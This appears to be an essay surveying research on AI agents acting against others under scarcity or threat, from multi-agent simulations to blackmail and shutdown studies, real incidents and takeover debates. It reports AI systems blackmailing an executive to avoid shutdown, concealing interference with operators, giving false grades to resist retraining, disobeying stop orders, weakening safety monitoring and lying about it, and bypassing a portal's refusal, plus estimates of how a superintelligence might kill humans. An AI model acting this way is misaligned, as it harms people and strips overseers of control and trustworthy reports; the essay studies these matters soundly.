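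## Simulated agents competing for food

Historians still disagree about the Sutherland estate's motives, because they have to infer them from letters and conduct. In a simulation, experimenters can choose the agents' goal and change only the supply of food. If the agents then treat each other differently, a change of goal cannot be the reason.

### Apples and a beam

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built a simple video game called Gathering. Two players move around a grid and collect apples, which earn one point each and grow back after a delay. A player can also fire a beam in a straight line, and a rival hit twice disappears from the game for a while. Removing the rival earns no points, and neither player's reward depends on the other's score.

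Each player is a small neural network that learns by trial and error from a picture of the grid around it. The learning algorithm treats the rival as another moving object in the surroundings, so the players are indifferent to each other by construction.

Leibo and colleagues trained pairs of players for 40 million steps, varying how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit removed a player from the game. Players fired more often when apples were scarce or when a hit removed the rival for longer.

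A rough calculation shows why. Firing pays when

n × (a − s) > t × s,

where s is the number of apples a player picks per step while sharing, a is the number it picks alone, n is how many steps the rival stays away, and t is how many steps the player spends aiming. Suppose that a player can pick at most one apple every two steps, that aiming takes 10 steps and that a hit removes the rival for 25. If four apples grow back every ten steps, each player gets 0.2 apples a step while sharing and 0.4 alone. An attack gains 25 × 0.2 = 5 apples and costs 10 × 0.2 = 2. If ten apples grow back every ten steps, both players are already picking as fast as they can, so an attack gains nothing and costs 5.

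In the experiments too, even players that gave a lot of weight to future rewards did not learn to attack when apples grew back faster than a player could collect them. When apples were scarcer, these players attacked more than short-sighted ones, because attacking brings extra apples only once the rival is gone. Players that learned from a larger store of past experience attacked less, because practice improves dodging more than aiming and so made their rivals harder to hit.

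Larger networks attacked more in the apple game, where hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. They cooperated more in a second game, Wolfpack, where two wolves earn more by catching their prey together, but hunting as a pair is harder to learn than hunting alone. In both games, the larger networks were better at learning whichever rewarding behaviour took more skill, so the results don't show that more capable agents are more aggressive in general.

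A player could also have a defensive reason to fire. Two players who keep removing each other both get turns alone with the apples, whereas a peaceful player with an aggressive rival gets none. In most of the settings where individual and joint gain conflicted, each player scored more by attacking, whether or not the other attacked, although both would have scored more if neither attacked than if both did.

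Nobody supposes that these networks have interests, so "hostile" here means only that the same move would be hostile if the rival could suffer from it. In that sense, Gathering is good evidence that hostile behavior does not require a hostile aim. It also shows that peaceful behavior can be misleading. Someone who watched only the games with plenty of apples might have concluded that the players were harmless, although they had the same reward as the players that fired. The game cannot show how likely a real AI system is to be indifferent to people, because the experimenters built indifference into the players.

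### Language models with nothing to eat

Researchers still use Gathering. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) uses a version with about 120 places for apples to test strategies written by language models. In other experiments, language models play the game themselves, usually without being trained for it. These models start with whatever they learned from human writing.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In the adapted version, an agent uses two units of energy to move and one to stay put, and gains 50 from a food source. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can also send messages, share energy and reproduce. The prompt set no goal, but it included the rules, among them that agents could "attack and kill other agents" nearby to get their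 energy.

In a world with food and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked at times. To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami put two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no food. An agent could last about 20 steps by standing still, and roughly twice as long by killing its neighbour.

The researchers repeated this test with one added sentence telling the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. In a separate test, they told agents to fetch treasure from beyond a strip of deadly poison.

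| Model | Attacked, no food | Shared, no food | Attacked, told it was a game | Obeyed the order to cross poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 0% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 17% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83% | 0% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 100% |
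| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 83% |

These figures are all multiples of one-sixth, which suggests about six trials for each, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of six. The comparison with the world where food was plentiful is loose, because that world also had many more agents. The differences between models are clearer. Five of the eight never attacked, even when there was no food, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually gave energy away.

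Some attackers sent polite messages. One told its neighbour, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive", and another assured its target that there were no hard feelings. These messages are consistent with hostile conduct without a hostile aim, but a model's account of its reasons is weak evidence of what caused the attack.

The results don't fit a single survival instinct very well, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that the models have absorbed something like one from human writing. Gemini 2.5 Pro killed to live longer in half the trials, but it walked into the poison every time someone told it to. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually refused to cross the poison, even though it gave away energy it needed.

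They also take GPT-4o's restraint in the "game" as a sign that its earlier attacks were serious. But the model may have been continuing a survival story, since two starving strangers with no food in sight sound like the opening of one, and such stories often contain killing and regret. *Why Are We Moral?* (2025) describes a case that resembles a popular account of evolution. Its prompt told an agent to put its own survival and reproduction first, but didn't tell it to attack anyone. When resources were scarce, the agent labeled another agent with the same instructions "same type, most dangerous" and attacked it repeatedly. The victim never fought back, and a group of agents with moral instructions eventually killed the attacker.

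The harm is the same whether or not a model is acting out a story, but the difference matters for predicting what the model will do, because more food might not stop a model that is acting out a story, while a change of wording might. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, gave language models playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma the same character description in different layouts, such as a paragraph or a table. The layout alone shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, but another model's by only one. Six trials with one prompt are therefore weak evidence about any model's character.

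### Taking power from hospitals

In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), the potential victims are people, though fictional ones. Four copies of a model try to survive for 13 turns, and each agent uses one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid. The agents are warned in the prompt that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, and that tapping it directly harms people. In the condition with the least power, equal shares of the battery would keep all four agents alive. In the other two conditions, they start with enough power to survive without drawing on either source.

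Five of the 11 models behaved significantly differently depending on the power supply, and scarcity made some of them worse. Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid, taking power from hospitals, about 20 times per run even when power was plentiful and it had no need to, and 31 times when power was scarce. Claude 3.5 Haiku hardly ever tapped the grid in any condition.

This suggests that scarcity is not the only cause of harm. When apples were plentiful in Gathering, agents had no motive to attack, because stopping to aim lost them apples and gained them none. Here, agents with plenty of power didn't need more, but a model that treated collecting power as the goal of the game could still have a reason to tap the grid. *The Energy Society* (2026) also complicates the role of scarcity. Its agents use up their own supply as they generate text, and the smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when that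 supply was scarce.

Mohammadi and Yavari also changed the agents' behavior without supplying more power. They described a feeling of guilt to the agent each time it tapped the grid, and a feeling of satisfaction each time it cooperated. In the condition with the least power, this cut Gemini 2.0 Flash's taps from 69 per hundred turns to 15.

They acknowledge that in all the experiments so far, the designers supplied the harmful action. An agent given a short list of moves that includes killing may kill partly because the option is listed. Masumori and Ikegami tried milder wordings, such as "attack" alone, and got similar results, but killing was still on the list. Designers can avoid this problem by giving agents only a shared resource and letting them decide how much to take.

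### Sharing a lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, which simulates a fishery. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the agents catch 50 tons in total, the lake is full again the next month. If they catch 60, the remaining 40 tons grow to only 80, and a second catch of 60 leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. The fishery collapses when the stock falls below five tons.

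Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this and two equivalent settings, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%, while most models never did.

In the four most successful models, overuse rose by 22% when the agents could not communicate. Resources also lasted four months longer on average when agents read a sentence stating how much each could take without shrinking the stock if everyone took the same amount. This reminder gave agents the answer to a calculation that many had been getting wrong, without asking them to be kinder, so part of the overuse probably came from poor arithmetic rather than greed.

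Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, improved GovSim results without letting the agents talk. When copies of one model try to predict each other, they tend to make the same prediction and the same adjustment, like two people who keep stepping aside in the same direction. Yuan and colleagues instead had each agent work out a division of labour from its role and the shared situation, and the total gain rose from 207 to 400.

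However, better reasoning does not always help. In Mori and Johnson's *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026), agents independently decided whether to request a unit from a system with limited capacity. They often did worse than they would have by flipping coins, and more capable agents overloaded the system more often.

GovSim also includes a fairly direct test of indifference. Piatti and colleagues let four GPT-4o agents agree on catch limits for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximize its own profit and be indifferent to the others' welfare. The survival rate fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch per agent roughly halved. The newcomer had not seen the earlier discussions, so ignorance may explain part of the damage. In one run it caught a lot at first, then cut back after the others talked to it.

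Even a selfish fisher has a reason to listen to the others, because it will need fish next month. But the others have less influence over an agent that can take a lot without them. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) compares groups of equals with groups that have a dominant member. Among equals, most of the models tested lasted all 12 rounds. Under a dominant agent, the group's survival fell as that agent took more (a correlation of −0.93 across six models) and was only weakly related to how well the models reasoned.

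### The same demand with slower regrowth

*Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of plenty and scarcity. Four copies of a model share a store of electricity that holds 60 kilowatt-hours and starts half full. Each agent's prompt includes an instruction to keep its own supply running and a warning that heavy use can reduce what the whole group has later, but no request to cooperate. The agents cannot talk, attack or see what the others take.

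After using its own daytime surplus, each agent is 2.75 kilowatt-hours short every night, so the group needs 11 from the store. The store regrows each day by

r × S × (1 − S/60),

where S is the amount in it and r is the regrowth rate. Regrowth is greatest when the store is half full. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues changed only r, keeping the prompt, the demand and the available actions the same. The table shows how far the store was below half full on average over 24 rounds.

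| Greatest regrowth per round (kWh) | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | Grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.75 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 11 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 10 | 13.2% | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| 9.17 | 39.4% | 45.5% | 57.6% |

Once the store is less than half full, it regrows more slowly as it shrinks, so the losses get larger if the agents keep taking the same amount. At the lowest rate, r is 0.611, so a half-full store regrows by 9.17 kilowatt-hours and has a net loss of 1.83 if the agents take 11. At 10 kilowatt-hours, it regrows by about 5.1 and has a net loss of 5.9. In 29 of the 30 runs at this rate, the store ended up practically empty.

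The agents could have avoided this by using less or storing more of their daytime surplus. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues calculated that even purely self-interested users would preserve the store if they valued each round's service at 95% of the previous round's, but would drain it at 90%. Selfishness alone therefore does not explain the result. The models behaved as if they were impatient, though the experiment cannot distinguish impatience from poor planning or a failure to coordinate. More reasoning effort reduced Gemini's shortfall from 45.5% to 10.2% but made no clear difference for the other two models.

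The agents had no weapons, so an attack option in the prompt cannot explain these results. The results are also less like a story about killing for food. But the harm was milder, and it fell on the agents that caused it as well as on their neighbours.

### Voting someone out

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let the agents in a GovSim fishery make laws, which they write as short computer programs and vote on. A law can limit catches, move fish between accounts or expel a member. The five agents each need seven units of fish a round, 35 in total. The lake can supply 50 units a round in the plentiful version but only 28 in the harshest, enough for four agents.

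When food was plentiful, 75% of communities with the power to make laws lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of those without it, although the difference could be due to chance given the number of comparisons. In the harshest version, the shares were only 2.5% and zero. The agents often proposed expelling someone, but they almost always voted against it when a preview showed who would be expelled. Most of these proposals would have expelled at least two members, often including the agent who made the proposal.

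The agents' reluctance to accept expulsions depended heavily on presentation. Rehm showed voters different previews of the same law, which expelled a member. Only 8% of votes were in favour when the preview named someone who would go at once, compared with 55% when it named nobody and the expulsion would happen only in a later crisis. Most voters in the second condition mentioned the expulsion when they explained their vote, so they had not missed it. In another test under severe scarcity, agents accepted their own expulsion 91% of the time after a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5% of the time after one about self-interest.

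Two changes each raised the success rate in the harshest version to 27.5%, or 11 communities in 40. When the agents could reason for longer, all 11 successful communities survived by expelling members. When the community instead started with a treasury of 100 units, the agents almost never proposed expelling anyone, and ten of the 11 successful communities kept all five members. But the agents still had to pass a law to share out the treasury, and the other 29 communities failed.

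## AI agents whose operators can replace them

The agents in the fisheries could vote one another out, but they had no operator watching them who could replace them. AI agents at work do have such an operator, which is the feature natural selection most plainly lacks. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, examines how agents treat people with that power.

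As VentureBeat reported, the researchers put 16 leading models to work in fictional companies, with access to company email and freedom to act without asking. In the best-known scenario, a model learned that the company would shut it down at five that afternoon. It also learned that Kyle Johnson, an executive who could postpone the shutdown, was having an affair. The researchers varied whether the model's goal conflicted with the company's plans and whether the model was threatened with replacement.

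When models faced both a goal conflict and a threat of replacement, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of trials, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. With a goal conflict but no threat, all 16 models leaked a military contractor's confidential documents at least some of the time. With a threat but no goal conflict, models still resorted to blackmail, even though the researchers had told them that the replacement shared their goals. Hryszko (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter–Möbius Loops?*, cites a follow-up by Gomez in which two of ten models produced coercive messages without a goal conflict or an imminent threat.

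Blackmail and leaking are different offences, so these results don't show which pressure is stronger. But the two scenarios involve different features that evolution lacks, and either feature was enough to produce hostile conduct. The contractor held documents that were useful for the model's goal, much as the Sutherland valleys were useful to the landlord. In the replacement scenario, the company could stop the model.

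However, the researchers created the conflict through the models' instructions, not through training. They wrote in a goal, such as serving American interests, and then had the company change direction. The study therefore tests what agents do when goals conflict, not how often training produces a conflict.

Blackmail is harder to explain when there is no conflict of goals. The woman who hid from Ev stood to end up worse off, judged by what she wanted at the time. Judged the same way, a model loses nothing if its successor will pursue the same objectives, and Hryszko argues that an agent that cared only about its goal would be indifferent to being replaced. Some models doubted that the replacement shared their aims, which would give them a motive. Others simply wrote that self-preservation was critical.

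Hryszko suggests that training rewards models both for pleasing users and for suspecting them, and that a threat switches them from one habit to the other. In 3,000 trials with four models, Hryszko changed only how the instructions described the model's relationship with people, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate of coercion fell from 41.5% to 19.0%. The other three models coerced too rarely, if at all, to allow a comparison. The result is good evidence that wording matters, but it doesn't establish that training caused the problem in the way Hryszko suggests.

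### Objections to the scenario

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare such studies to attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language, in which enthusiastic researchers unknowingly prompted the signs they hoped to see. Summerfield and colleagues note that, according to the blackmail study's own supplementary material, the scenario closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put strong pressure on the model. They also want better controls. For example, a model told to recommend dessert A but also told that dessert B was superior might waver between the two, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity.

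Gomez's follow-up supports part of this criticism. When the models had an outside channel for raising their concerns, the blackmail rate across all ten fell from 38.73% to 1.21%. Explicit orders not to endanger people or exploit their private affairs had a weaker effect in the original study, cutting blackmail from 96% to 37%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models, but most of the blackmail seems to have depended on the models having no better option.

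Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for self-preservation in this study and one other as "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the danger. One of their concerns is that a model with only one way to keep its goal may just be solving the problem the researchers set.

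These objections are convincing about how often models would behave this way. A 96% rate in a scenario built to produce blackmail doesn't show how common it would be in real offices, and the researchers said they had not seen such conduct in real deployments. The objections are weaker against the finding that a conflict or a threat can lead a model to harm people. The hopeful argument depends on agents holding back when harming somebody would serve their goals, and scenarios in which harm is the only way to keep the goal test this directly.

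Another difficulty is that a model may guess it is being tested. Claude blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the trials in which it concluded that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test. Models may behave better when they think they are being tested, in which case tests understate the danger. But the researchers sorted the trials by what Claude concluded and did not control what it believed. A model that was playing out a story might both call the situation real and commit the blackmail because it fit the plot.

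Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, looked more closely at how the presentation affects the result. They gave one model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, many pairs of goals and harms, and asked whether it would do the harm or lose the goal. More important goals pushed it towards harm and more severe harms pushed it towards refusal. Adding the two effects together explained over half of the variation in pairs held back for testing. When the model instead had to discover the conflict by reading a mailbox, it did harm less often, but mostly because it never got as far as choosing. They separate the two possibilities as follows:

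harmful-action rate = (share of runs that reach a choice) × (share of those choices that are harmful).

Suppose one agent reaches a choice in 10% of runs and chooses harm in half of those, while another reaches a choice in every run and chooses harm in 5%. Both act harmfully in 5% of runs. But if the first agent became as good as the second at finding the relevant emails, and its preferences stayed the same, it would act harmfully in 50% of runs.

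### Newer models

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on Anthropic's test, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute the earlier models' failures to safety training that consisted almost entirely of chat, with no practice in using tools. When the models had to act for themselves, they seem to have treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AI systems often do in science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

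Training the model on about 10,000 examples of the assistant behaving well in similar scenarios reduced misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also gave good ethical reasons, misconduct fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant advised users about their own dilemmas, worked equally well on the same test and better on a broader assessment.

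Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in situations unlike its training it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios. A perfect score on the test is therefore better evidence of how Opus 4.5 behaves in other situations than of how Sonnet 4.5 does.

In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) looked for new failures in models from several companies. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company has objected to an experiment on another model, but its operators have decided to go ahead. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed this in 11 of them. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference in one of 20 runs, and the other ten models never did in a total of 200 runs. Open interference was much more common. For example, Claude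 Opus 4.6 overrode its operators in 13 of 20 runs but told them about it.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these figures, because they searched for failures and adjusted the scenario to some models more than others. The results also give some reason to doubt that models behave well when they suspect a test, since Gemini concealed its interference in seven of the 12 runs in which it mentioned that possibility and in four of the other eight.

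Gemini had objected that the experiment would remove a model's ability to withdraw consent, and it deceived the people it worked for out of concern for another AI system. The agents here were not trying to save themselves. An agent can therefore act against its principal out of something like kindness, and an operator who looked only for signs of self-preservation would miss such cases.

Lynch and colleagues ran another experiment, on operators' power to correct future models. They asked models to grade transcripts in which Claude had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. When warned that a truthful grade would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong grade 85.6% of the time. It did so 16.7% of the time when the wrong grade would discourage refusals. When it could decline to grade the transcript, it gave the wrong grade only 4.4% of the time,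 even with the original warning. As with Gomez's outside channel, a permitted way to object removed most of the misconduct, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong grade 26.7% of the time when it could decline.

### Orders to stop

Most orders to stop work involve no affair or ethical dilemma. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted ordinary stop orders into recordings of agents at work and had seven models continue from there. The orders gave various reasons, such as a cancelled task or an emergency elsewhere, and the models could check whether an order came from the operator. In 63,000 tests, the models disobeyed 0.8% of the time on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a harder-to-manage set of terminal tasks and 1.4% in recorded conversations with developers.

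The models mostly gave mundane reasons for disobeying. Some thought the order looked suspicious, while others put the task first or said they had nearly finished. In all three settings, the models disobeyed least when the order was to cancel the task, as one would expect if agents mainly want to finish their work. An agent determined to keep running would have had as much reason to ignore a cancellation as any other order. In the developer conversations, 60.8% of the disobedient responses came even after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine.

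Disobedience was usually more common when the models could not check the order. On the terminal tasks, Claude Fable 5's rate rose from 0% to 23.0% and Qwen 3.8 27B's from 11.7% to 47.5%. Some of this caution protects the operator, because a stranger can easily sabotage an agent that stops for anybody, although such an agent is also easy for its operator to correct. When Biyani and colleagues planted 32 unauthorized orders to stop in material that the agents read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26, Fable 5 obeyed one and Qwen obeyed none.

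*Understanding when and why agents scheme*, by Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, also found little resistance. They built four realistic settings in which an agent could scheme to preserve itself, gain resources or protect its goals. Without special encouragement, scheming rates were close to zero, except for Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which reached 3% in one setting. Instructions written to make agents more independent and goal-directed could produce high rates, but instructions taken from commercial products rarely did.

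An agent may still favour itself without disobeying anyone. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the same model in two roles, first as a system facing termination and then as its proposed replacement, with the same performance figures both times. Biased models recommend keeping the old system in the first role and installing the new one in the second. The bias was strongest when the new system performed less than 2% better and the choice was therefore most debatable. An operator who asks an agent whether to replace it should therefore be wary of the answer, even if the agent would comply with a shutdown.

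On this evidence, most agents accept correction most of the time. This is more informative than human openness about contraception, because the operators can interfere. But that power can also give agents a reason to hide their opposition, as it did with Ev, so low rates of open refusal cannot show how an agent would behave if it expected its resistance to succeed.

### People outside the arrangement

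On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent was looking for figures on public spending on medicine, was refused, and found a way around the refusal. It saw aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", while the prime minister called the situation "obviously unacceptable".

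Nothing suggests that the agent meant to harm Australia. It was trying to answer a question that OpenAI had set in an internal evaluation. But the portal had denied it access to the files, and the government had an interest in keeping it out. The agent's conduct was hostile in the same sense as that of the man who watered his lawn from the shared well.

The case also differs from the laboratory scenarios, in which the party that can replace the agent is also the one it acts against. The Australian government, whose files the agent had entered, could refuse it access but could not correct or replace it. OpenAI could stop the agent. It noticed the breach in August, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, and told the government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the breach. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports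 that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed it. An operator's power to replace an agent does little to protect other people until somebody notices what the agent has done.

The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recounts a news report of a smaller Australian case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. Only one customer can take each place in a class, so an assistant that served its user faithfully and gave other customers no weight would have had no reason to leave the list alone.

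An agent can also act against an outsider who has some power over it. Lynch and colleagues describe an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. Of these cases, this one most resembles the blackmail scenario, and it happened outside a laboratory. One incident cannot show how common such behaviour is, but it weakens the objection that agents coerce people only in scenarios written by researchers.

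### What "benign" means

According to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring during coding work and that one had falsely denied it. The company said this behaviour could be "benign" over-persistence.

The word "benign" seems to describe the agents' aim. An over-persistent agent aims to finish the job, not to escape supervision, and reads ordinary instructions too broadly. In that sense the man at the well was benign too. But weakening the monitoring was hostile conduct rather than benign divergence, even if nothing else went wrong. A company that relies on monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour has a strong interest in keeping it on.

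The agents' aim still matters because it affects which remedy will work. Clearer instructions should help if the agents misunderstood the old ones, but agents that tend to avoid monitoring may find another justification next time. OpenAI said it did not yet have a satisfying explanation, so "benign" was still a hypothesis about the agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company was testing for a tendency to avoid monitoring.

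The two explanations may also be hard to distinguish. If training rewards an agent for finished work and safeguards sometimes slow that work down, the agent could learn to treat safeguards as obstacles without having a goal of avoiding supervision. Its operators would still no longer be able to see what it was doing. Persistence alone does not easily explain the false denial, which did not help finish the coding job, although the agent may have been wrong about what it had done.

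## A superintelligence that can use the matter and energy people need

OpenAI could have switched off the agent that entered the Medicare portal if anyone there had noticed in time. Suppose instead that nobody can stop an AI system, and that it can use everything people need to live. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares asks why such a system would kill people rather than leave them alone if it were completely indifferent to them.

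Soares first considers living things as fuel, which an AI could burn to think or build faster. Soares half remembers, but does not vouch for, a calculation that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as collecting a day's sunlight on the same area.

An indifferent AI could gain from harvesting the biosphere even though the sun holds vastly more energy. If harvesting a forest yields 10 units of energy and uses 2, the AI gains 8, whether it already has a hundred units or a trillion. Taking only the sun's energy would also kill people. If the AI built a Dyson sphere, a shell or swarm of collectors that captures nearly all of a star's light, Earth would freeze.

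People could also be a danger to a superintelligence, because if they had built one they could build another, which might be a serious rival to the first. Soares thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent this.

Soares argues that cows survive partly because nobody can yet turn their parts into anything more useful than a cow, while horses people no longer need survive because some people like them. An AI that liked having people around would spare them too, if it preferred this to whatever it could make from their bodies. But Soares expects that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it completely.

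The points about fuel, sunlight and spare parts depend on what people hold or need, so they would apply even if everyone were asleep. The point about a rival AI depends on people's capacity to resist, which they could have with only a few computers. As an AI gets stronger, people pose less of a threat to it, but it has more ways to use what they need, so their weakness protects them only from being harmed to prevent resistance.

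### The cost of sparing people

Paul Christiano replied in the comments that an AI takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he thought Soares had poorly explained why the chance was so high. He estimated that an AI would gain only about a billionth to a trillionth of its resources by killing people.

Most of that gain would come from saving time. Industry growing as fast as possible would ruin the climate, probably well before anyone had built a Dyson sphere. Keeping Earth livable might delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, gives a similar estimate. It adds that an AI could save still more by keeping people in shelters, or only as computer simulations of their brains.

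Yudkowsky calculated the cost of sunlight alone in a 2024 essay. If a Dyson sphere has the same radius as Earth's orbit, R, and Earth's own radius is r, then the gap needed to keep Earth lit is a share of the sphere's surface equal to

πr² / 4πR² = ¼ (r/R)².

With r at 6,400 kilometres and R at 150 million, this comes to about 4.5 parts in ten billion.

| What the AI would give up | Estimated share of its resources |
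|---|---|
| Everything it could gain by killing people (Christiano) | A billionth to a trillionth |
| The sunlight that falls on Earth (Yudkowsky) | About 1 part in 2.2 billion of the sun's output |
| The gain from wrecking Earth's environment (Greenblatt) | Probably less than a billionth |
| What it takes to keep people only as simulations (Greenblatt) | Perhaps a trillionth |

These figures assume technology that does not exist. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) urges forecasters to think harder about what it would take to build a Dyson sphere. But the estimates would have to be wrong by a very large factor for sparing people to take a large share of the resources of an AI with a whole solar system to itself.

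Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether a superintelligence would spare people because doing so takes such a small share of its resources. Christiano points out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people would spend more than that on many odd causes, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. Yudkowsky compares the sunlight to $77 of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault will not send a stranger $77 just because he can afford it. A commenter answered that Arnault has given tens of millions of dollars to charity, so it would have been right to expect him to spare something for the less fortunate.

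Yudkowsky's comparison still works against the claim that an AI will leave Earth alone because space is large. A rich person can afford a gift and still have no reason to give it. But Christiano claims that a very small reason would be enough, and the comparison has no bearing on that claim. He adds that because sparing people would take so little of the AI's resources, a slight wish for them to die would also decide the outcome.

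### When a month is expensive

Christiano thinks people are more likely to die in a conflict than to be harvested by an indifferent AI. One possibility is a war between AI systems, in which an AI that delayed briefly could lose far more than a billionth of the resources at stake.

Suppose two AIs start with the same number of factories and each can double its factories every ten days. If one loses thirty days by keeping Earth livable, the other doubles three times and has eight times as many factories. The careful AI's share of the total falls from one-half to one-ninth. An AI with no rivals would lose almost nothing from the same delay, because nobody else would take the resources it had not yet reached.

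An AI might also kill people because it was too weak to be sure of controlling them. It might carry out threats to make governments back down, or see no other way to stop people from interfering. Christiano thinks that a very powerful AI could make itself safe from people using much less than a trillionth of its resources, so this danger is greatest when the two sides are closer in strength. Kildonan's tenants likewise faced soldiers when the two sides were closer in strength, although the tenants' strength also won them concessions.

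Soares replied that he does not expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. If he is right, one of Christiano's main reasons for expecting deaths no longer applies, and Soares's forecast depends more on the AI not caring about people at all.

Greenblatt estimates the odds of these possibilities, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already taken over. He gives an 85% chance that they would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, because the AIs might be competing, might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a great deal to them, or might never get round to something so unimportant. This leaves 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, or roughly a 70% chance that the AIs would care at least slightly and that slight care would be enough.

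After some adjustments, Greenblatt puts the chance of extinction at about 25%. Industrial expansion accounts for 15 percentage points of this, the takeover itself for about 5, and AIs that actively want people dead for about 4. He expects about half of all people to die on average.

He calls these low-effort notes on a very speculative subject, and the result depends heavily on the first number, the 85% chance of slight care. A commenter who accepted the general reasoning put that chance at no more than 10–15%, and using 12% lowers the result from 68% to about 10%. Under Soares's post, another commenter gave a 50% chance that a misaligned AI in control would kill more than 99% of people, but gave figures of one-third and 20% elsewhere in the discussion. Because these estimates vary so much, they are useful mainly for showing which assumptions matter.

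### Care for what?

A billionth of an AI's resources might also be very large in absolute terms. In the discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, a commenter supposes that preserving Earth requires giving up one galaxy out of a billion. A galaxy contains a hundred billion stars, so an AI that slightly prefers people to one more star might still prefer the galaxy to people.

Another commenter's example is an AI that counts each person it kills as a loss of 1 and each star it can use as a gain of 1,000. Killing eight billion people is then as bad as losing eight million stars. The AI would give up the solar system to avoid that, but it would kill everyone to gain a galaxy of 100 billion stars, which is worth 100 trillion to it. It would give up the galaxy to spare them only if it counted each death as a loss of more than 12,500.

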